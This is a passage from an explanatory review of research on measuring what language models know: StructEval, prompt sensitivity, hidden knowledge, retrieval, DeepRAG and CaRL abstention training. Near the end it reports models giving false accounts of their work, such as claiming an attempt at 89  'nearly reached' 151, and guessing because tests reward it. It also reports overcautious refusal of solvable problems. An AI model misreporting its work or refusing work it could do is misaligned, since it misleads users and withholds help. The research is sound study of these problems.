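Cao and colleagues claimed only that their method reduces bias "under given assumptions" and said they did not intend to create a "universal correct" way of probing. They also left automatically tuned prompts out of the graph, because tuning adds parameters and further unknown correlations.

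### StructEval: many questions in place of one

Two years later, the group tried changing the questions themselves. In *StructEval*, Cao, Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that a single question cannot show whether a model answered correctly through ability, memorisation or guessing. Their system takes an existing question, such as "Which one is not a variety of apple?", and generates a set of related ones.

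One way to generate new questions from an existing one uses Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that sorts learning into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. GPT-3.5 identifies what the original question tests (here, apple cultivars), and a search system finds relevant Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 then writes candidate questions for each level from those passages. The system discards any question that makes no sense without the passage, has an answer it cannot confirm from the passage, or is answered correctly by every model in a test pool.

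The other method starts with the concepts a person would need to answer the original question. The system looks them up in Wikidata and turns useful triples into new questions, taking the wrong options from the same category as the right answer. Together, the two methods expanded 13,100 MMLU questions to 168,900. People checked 200 generated questions per benchmark, and between 94.5 and 98 per cent passed on relevance, answerability and correctness.

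To test resistance to memorising, the team trained two versions of each of five models. One version saw the test questions with their answers, and the other saw an equal number of unrelated questions. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B on MMLU:

| Version of MMLU | Trained on other questions | Trained on the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.27 | 90.98 | 31.71 |
| Paraphrased | 58.20 | 86.05 | 27.85 |
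| Answer options reordered | 58.94 | 78.04 | 19.10 |
| StructEval | 56.53 | 57.32 | 0.79 |

StructEval removed nearly all of the unfair gain, while paraphrasing left most of it. Memorising the answers to the original questions barely helped models answer the related ones. The experiment did not test what happens when StructEval's own questions leak. The team has published those questions, so future models may train on them. The team's solution is to keep generating new ones.

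A test can also resist contamination by measuring something different from the original. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, point out that replacing a maths test with a history test would make leaked maths answers useless. They therefore also check fidelity, the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result before and after the test is updated. None of the 20 updating methods they tried combined high fidelity with high resistance to contamination. They did not try StructEval, but some of the methods they tried extend questions to recall, application and analysis.

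StructEval's scores suggest that it doesn't faithfully reproduce the tests it is based on. LLaMA-2-13B, without contamination, scored 85.40 on the easy set of the ARC science exam and 72.04 on the hard set. On StructEval's versions it scored 54.25 and 54.58, so the difference in difficulty disappeared. Discarding the questions that every model could answer probably contributed. The group wanted a broader test, so some change is intended, but the new score doesn't measure quite the same thing as the old one.

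The team also repeated the ranking with 13 models and 10,000 random sets of 15 MMLU subjects. The most common complete ranking appeared in 1.24 per cent of the sets with the original questions and still only 33.17 per cent with StructEval. StructEval's version has about 13 times as many questions, and a longer test gives steadier results even if its questions are no better.

### Are newer models still sensitive to wording?

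Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in later models came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. When they scored Gemma 2 9B by the probability of each answer option, its accuracy on ARC's hard set ranged from 25 to 90 per cent. When another model judged whether its written answers were right, the standard deviation of its accuracy across instructions fell from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between rankings of four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order. LAMA's scoring is also rigid, because the model's top word has to match a listed answer, so some of the variation in BERT's scores may have a similar cause.

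But Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions and answer format, and some answers still changed. Human checkers gave the same verdict under all 12 versions for 73 per cent of the questions they examined.

Rewording the questions themselves lowers scores but mostly preserves rankings. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found this across 34 models and six benchmarks in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), replacing words with synonyms cut the MMLU accuracy of 23 models by an average of 7.72 points. The models' ranking barely changed, with a Kendall's tau (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.98. The ranking changed more on a clinical test, where tau was 0.89.

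Not every reworded question was equivalent to the original. One of the study's examples replaces the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" with "ladder of necessities", and a model that gets the reworded question wrong may still know Maslow's theory.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models an average of about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of a set of school maths problems in their original wording and 99.2 per cent in at least one wording, but only 38.2 per cent in every wording.

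The 38.2 score is very strict. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of success on each of 21 wordings would get all 21 right on only 34 per cent of problems. The score shows that occasional failures are spread over many problems, but average accuracy could still be high. Thakur and colleagues also used a language model to check that the rewordings kept the same answer, and did not measure how often it agreed with people.

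### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Averaging over prompts can still miss facts that a model holds but rarely states. To find such facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

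One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent, and it gave the correct answer the higher probability in only three pairs. A simple classifier using the model's internal numbers ranked all eight pairs correctly.

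Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the classifier found 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best method based on output probabilities. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. For 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers kept the test facts out of the classifier's training to reduce the risk that it learned the answers itself. Their definition of knowledge averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only one to save computation, so another wording might have led the model to produce some of the missing answers.

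Measuring hidden knowledge can change how models rank. When the models answered normally, Gemma got 22.7 per cent right, Llama 22.1 and Mistral 7B 18.8. When the classifier chose from 1,000 sampled answers, with the correct one added if it was missing, Llama got 34.5 per cent right, Mistral 33.9 and Gemma 27.6. Gemma's initial lead over Llama was tiny, but Gemma also fell behind Mistral, which it had led by 3.9 points.

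Other work suggests that a classifier is often unnecessary. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid, and it answered "yes" every time. A classifier on the model's internal numbers could tell valid from invalid conclusions, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" worked nearly as well. "Yes" always scored higher, but by less when the conclusion was invalid. Counting an answer as "yes" only when the gap was large enough raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

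The result in *Inside-Out* depends on the order of the answers, so a misplaced cut-off can't explain it. But a misplaced cut-off could explain other cases, so a success that doesn't show in a model's output isn't necessarily deeply buried knowledge.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, extended the question to much stronger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the article text that precedes it. They count it as known only if the model can answer questions in two wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band first played at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without first generating intermediate text, or "thinking".

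The definitions account for part of this gap, because encoding requires success on only one of two tasks, while knowing requires success on all four questions. The preceding text might also reveal some answers, as it did in the group's 2021 experiments with BERT, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

In their breakdown, wording had no significant effect in any of 104 tests, but these compared overall distributions of scores, so changes on individual facts could have cancelled out. Direction mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from little-read pages but could recall only 63.3 per cent of those without thinking.

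Models had no such trouble with reversed questions when they could choose from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, likewise found that models learn to verify facts before they can generate them. But recognition tests can overstate what a model knows. After training on an updated fact, some models accepted both the old answer and the new one.

In Calderon's study, thinking let reasoning models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. But thinking takes a lot of compute, and to use it only where it helps, a model must detect when its quick answer is likely to fail.

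## Can a model learn to recognise and admit what it does not know?

A model can learn this to some extent. The ISCAS group found in 2023 that models rarely declined to answer, even when told to. It has since trained small open models to search only when they need to and to give up on problems they cannot solve. The training works best on number puzzles and brings smaller gains on factual questions. A model that refuses at the right moment can still give a false account of what it tried.

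### Where the boundary lies

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between what it can answer correctly from parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights, and what it cannot. Because wording affects the answer, Li and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, draw the line twice. They represent a fact as a set of questions that ask for it. A model passes a question q if it gives the correct answer a a probability above some threshold ε:

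P(a | q) > ε

The outward boundary contains the facts that a model gets right on every question a tester tries. The wider parametric boundary contains every fact that the model would get right under at least one possible wording. A better prompt may bring out a fact that lies between the two. No prompt can bring out a fact beyond the parametric boundary, so the model has to look it up or decline to answer. Li and colleagues credit Yin and colleagues (2024) with an earlier formal definition that separates a model's knowledge of a fact from the effect of the prompt.

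The parametric boundary is hard to locate. Nobody can try every wording of a question, so repeated failure never proves that the model lacks a fact. A single correct answer is also weak evidence of knowledge, because the definition counts even a lucky guess as knowledge if its probability is high enough.

Training methods usually sample several answers to judge whether a question is within a model's reach. *KARL* (2026), a method for teaching models to abstain, describes a common rule that counts a question as within reach if any sampled answer is correct. The ISCAS group's latest paper requires more than half to be correct. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five has an 83 per cent chance of passing the first test in eight attempts, but will usually fail the second.

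Two of the group's studies found problems with the obvious remedy of training the missing facts into the model. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive or Forgetful?*, taught BERT and GPT-2 23 kinds of facts in rotation. Networks without pretraining lost each kind as soon as they learned the next, while pretrained ones gradually retained them all. Even then, related facts interfered with each other. For example, learning native languages damaged the models' memory of official languages more than learning occupations did. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, fine-tuned four models on multiple-choice questions they had got wrong. Training on the correct answers gave scores 5 to 10 points lower, on average, than training on the models' own wrong answers. Ren and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to express knowledge it already has,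 although they tested only multiple-choice questions.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

A developer can give a model documents to read instead of changing its weights. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond when none of the documents contains the answer. They prepared 300 English and 300 Chinese questions from recent news, so that models would be unlikely to know the answers. Each question came with five documents on a related subject. The researchers instructed the models to reply with a fixed sentence about insufficient information when the documents lacked the answer.

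The best of six models used that sentence for 31 per cent of the English questions. In Chinese, 6.33 per cent was typical and no model exceeded 8.67 per cent. Many replies refused in different wording, so the team also had ChatGPT judge whether replies were refusals. ChatGPT itself had the highest rates by that measure, but it still refused fewer than half the questions, 45 per cent in English and 43.33 per cent in Chinese. One model, asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, answered Germany, using figures from the 2018 games.

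Documents can also override what a model knows. ChatGPT answered 89 per cent of a separate set of English questions correctly with no documents. When the team supplied documents with a false answer planted in them, its accuracy fell to 9 per cent, despite a warning in the instructions that documents might contain errors. These models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

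### Rewarding single statements

When an answer would be partly right, refusing outright withholds the correct part too. For example, a model may describe Alan Turing's work correctly but get his year of birth wrong. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents RLFH, a method designed to correct such errors without discouraging the rest of the answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely.

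The model writes an answer and then splits it into single factual statements. For each statement, the system retrieves Wikipedia passages, and the same model compares the statement with them. It labels the statement correct, wrong or too vague to settle, with separate labels for statements that it had hedged. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5. The reward for truthfulness is

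r = α · f(label) · |g(informativeness)|

Here f is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, g gives important statements more weight, and α balances this truthfulness reward against a second reward for informativeness, without which a model could avoid errors by saying almost nothing. The system assigns the truthfulness reward to the token where the statement ends, so the wrong birth year lowers the reward at that point in the answer.

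Qwen2.5-7B's average share of correct statements across three test sets rose from 0.638 to 0.668, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.639 to 0.686. When the team combined the feedback into one reward for the whole answer, the models reached only 0.651 and 0.647, so the finer feedback seems to help.

Qwen improved partly by saying less. After training, it answered 59 per cent of requests for biographies, down from 73 per cent. Its average number of correct statements fell from 20.9 to 17.5, while wrong ones fell from 23.1 to 15.5. Llama had a clearer gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Its correct statements rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and wrong ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1, but the training questions also came from HotpotQA.

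The share of correct statements doesn't measure how much a model leaves out. On biographies, a rival method brought Llama's share to 0.541, close to the 0.558 it reached with RLFH, but Llama made only 5.7 correct statements on average, compared with 17.3 with RLFH.

### Choosing between memory and search

RLFH uses Wikipedia during training, and the trained model answers without it. In *DeepRAG*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to search while answering, but only when they could not answer from memory.

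To answer a question such as "Was the director of *Jaws* born before the director of *Alien*?", the model writes a subquestion, such as who directed *Jaws*, and chooses whether to answer it from memory or search Wikipedia. After each step, it decides whether to give a final answer or use what it has learned to write another subquestion.

To produce training examples, the system tries both choices at every subquestion. The paths form a tree that splits in two at each step, so three subquestions give eight paths. The system explores the paths with the fewest searches first and stops when one ends in the correct final answer. In the first stage of training, the model imitates these successful paths to learn how to divide up questions and when to search.

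The second stage trains only the choice between memory and search. At each step of a successful path, the system treats the choice on that path as preferred, y(w), and the other as rejected, y(l). Training then reduces the loss

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y(w)) / π₀(y(w))) − log(π(y(l)) / π₀(y(l)))])

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a choice, given the question and the steps so far, and π₀ is the same probability at the start of the stage. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred choice becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

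This procedure treats a correct answer as a sign of knowledge, a mistake the group had criticised in LAMA. The *Jaws* question has only two possible answers, so a model that recalls both birth dates wrongly may still get it right. Because that path uses fewer searches, the system will select it over one that looked the dates up.

To check whether the model searched at the right times, the team used 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-step questions. They counted a question as known if the model could answer it by reasoning without search. About 28 per cent were known, so a method that always searches makes the right choice 72 per cent of the time. Such a method scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on known and unknown questions. DeepRAG scored 0.743 on this measure. The best earlier method, UAR, which uses a separately trained classifier, scored 0.648.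 UAR's plain accuracy was slightly higher than DeepRAG's (0.756 against 0.749).

DeepRAG had trained on questions from the same dataset. On WebQuestions, which it had not trained on, it averaged 0.36 searches per question it got wrong, so it must have answered at least 64 per cent of those questions without searching. Searching might not have helped, since a Llama model that always searched got 22.9 per cent of WebQuestions right and DeepRAG got 32.7 per cent.

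The paper's headline result is a 21.99 per cent improvement in answer accuracy, with no explanation of the calculation. The figure matches the average relative gain over the best competing method for each base model. The scores below average exact matches and partial overlap with the correct answer across five datasets:

| Base model | Best competitor | DeepRAG | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
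| Llama 3 8B | 42.13 | 47.67 | 5.54 | 13.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.81 | 41.62 | 9.81 | 30.84% |

The average gain is about 7.7 points, which is still substantial. But the second stage, which is devoted to the choice between memory and search, added only 2.3 points for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen. Some of the remaining gain probably comes from better subquestions.

DeepRAG also has no way to decline. If the documents it retrieves contain nothing relevant, it answers from memory anyway.

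### Why models seldom give up

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied refusal with Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzles need no factual knowledge and get harder as more numbers are given. Five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, almost never refused, however often they failed. On the hardest puzzles, over 80 per cent of futile attempts remained even when the models were told to admit defeat. The instructions had some effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen model, but none on gpt-oss-120b.

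Between 57 and 68 per cent of the failures were plausible solutions with a hidden error. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, offered an expression that it said equalled 0.3 but came to 0.6. In most of the other failures, the model kept making new attempts without end. Even when instructions encouraged refusal, Qwen3-32B was overconfident much more often than overcautious. In 20 per cent of cases it attempted a puzzle it usually failed, and in 3.4 per cent it refused one it usually solved. These figures come from open models solving puzzles and may not carry over to factual questions or to the leading closed models.

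Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests encourage guessing. They expect some errors after pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while declining to answer scores 0. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

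The arithmetic is right, but it does not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from the scoring. *Knowing When to Quit* provides some direct evidence. When the team trained Qwen3-8B with rewards that treated refusals and wrong answers alike, its refusals on Countdown fell from 13.92 to 0.33 per cent, and those of the 14B model fell from 7.88 to 2.17 per cent.

### Making refusal worth more than a wrong answer

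The team's method, CaRL, gives a correct answer a reward of 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should refuse when p is below one half. A developer can move this threshold by changing the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is c points, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when p is above c/(1 + c), which is 75 per cent when c is 3. Three-way rewards are not new. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes TruthRL, a 2025 method that also distinguishes correct answers, false ones and expressions of uncertainty.

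A reward for refusing does little if the model almost never refuses. With this reward alone, Qwen3-8B refused only 0.5 per cent of Countdown puzzles. CaRL therefore turns failures into examples of refusal. It keeps the model's reasoning, removes the wrong final answer, inserts an apology and has the model summarise how far it got. The original attempt receives a reward of −1 and the rewritten one receives 0.

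This could teach a model to refuse everything, but the training compares each attempt with the average for the same puzzle. Suppose six of eight attempts succeed. The two failures add two refusals, and the average reward is (6 − 2 + 0)/10 = 0.4. A refusal earns 0, which is below average, so training discourages it. If only two of eight succeed, the six failures add six refusals and the average is (2 − 6 + 0)/14, or about −0.29. A refusal is now above average, so training encourages it.

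The table gives results in per cent before and after CaRL, with the wrong answers worked out by subtraction:

| Model and puzzle | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7 → 61.0 | 13.9 → 37.2 | 26.4 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3 → 67.3 | 7.9 → 32.5 | 28.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9 → 46.3 | 10.6 → 36.6 | 42.5 → 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8 → 44.9 | 18.6 → 38.9 | 30.6 → 16.3 |

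The models were trained on Countdown, where wrong answers nearly disappeared with no loss of correct ones. Some of this improvement carried over to Sudoku, which they had not been trained on. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. According to the text, untrained models never refuse, but the table shows some refusals. The reported share of unsolved Sudokus with a wrong answer fell from 89 to 43 per cent for the 8B model, but its accuracy and refusal rates imply a fall from 80 to 32. The improvement is large on either calculation.

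### The cost of refusing, and the difference from honesty

A model loses correct answers when it refuses problems it could have solved. After CaRL, the 14B model solved about six fewer Sudokus in every hundred. When the team instead used a simpler method, fine-tuning both models on a fixed collection of correct answers and refusals, the models refused over 90 per cent of Sudokus and solved none.

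The paper's "reliability" score can make such behaviour look acceptable, because it gives half a point for a refusal. A model that refused everything would score 0.5, slightly above the 0.497 reported for the untrained 8B model on Sudoku. Half a point may be fair for medical advice, where a wrong answer can do harm, but it seems too generous for a Sudoku, which a user can check in a minute.

One encouraging result comes from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam that requires knowledge as well as reasoning. After CaRL, the 8B model's accuracy fell only from 59.85 to 58.33 per cent. Its reliability score implies that it refused about 19 per cent of the questions, so most refusals probably replaced wrong answers. The team left open-domain factual questions for future work.

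A model can also search or refuse at the right time without being honest about what it knows. DeepRAG may search when its memory is inadequate, find nothing and still present a guess as its answer. In one published example from CaRL, the model had to make 151 from eight numbers and correctly gave up, but it added that its closest attempt, which came to 89, had "nearly reached the target". CaRL identifies a refusal by its wording, and its reward does not depend on whether the explanation that follows is true.
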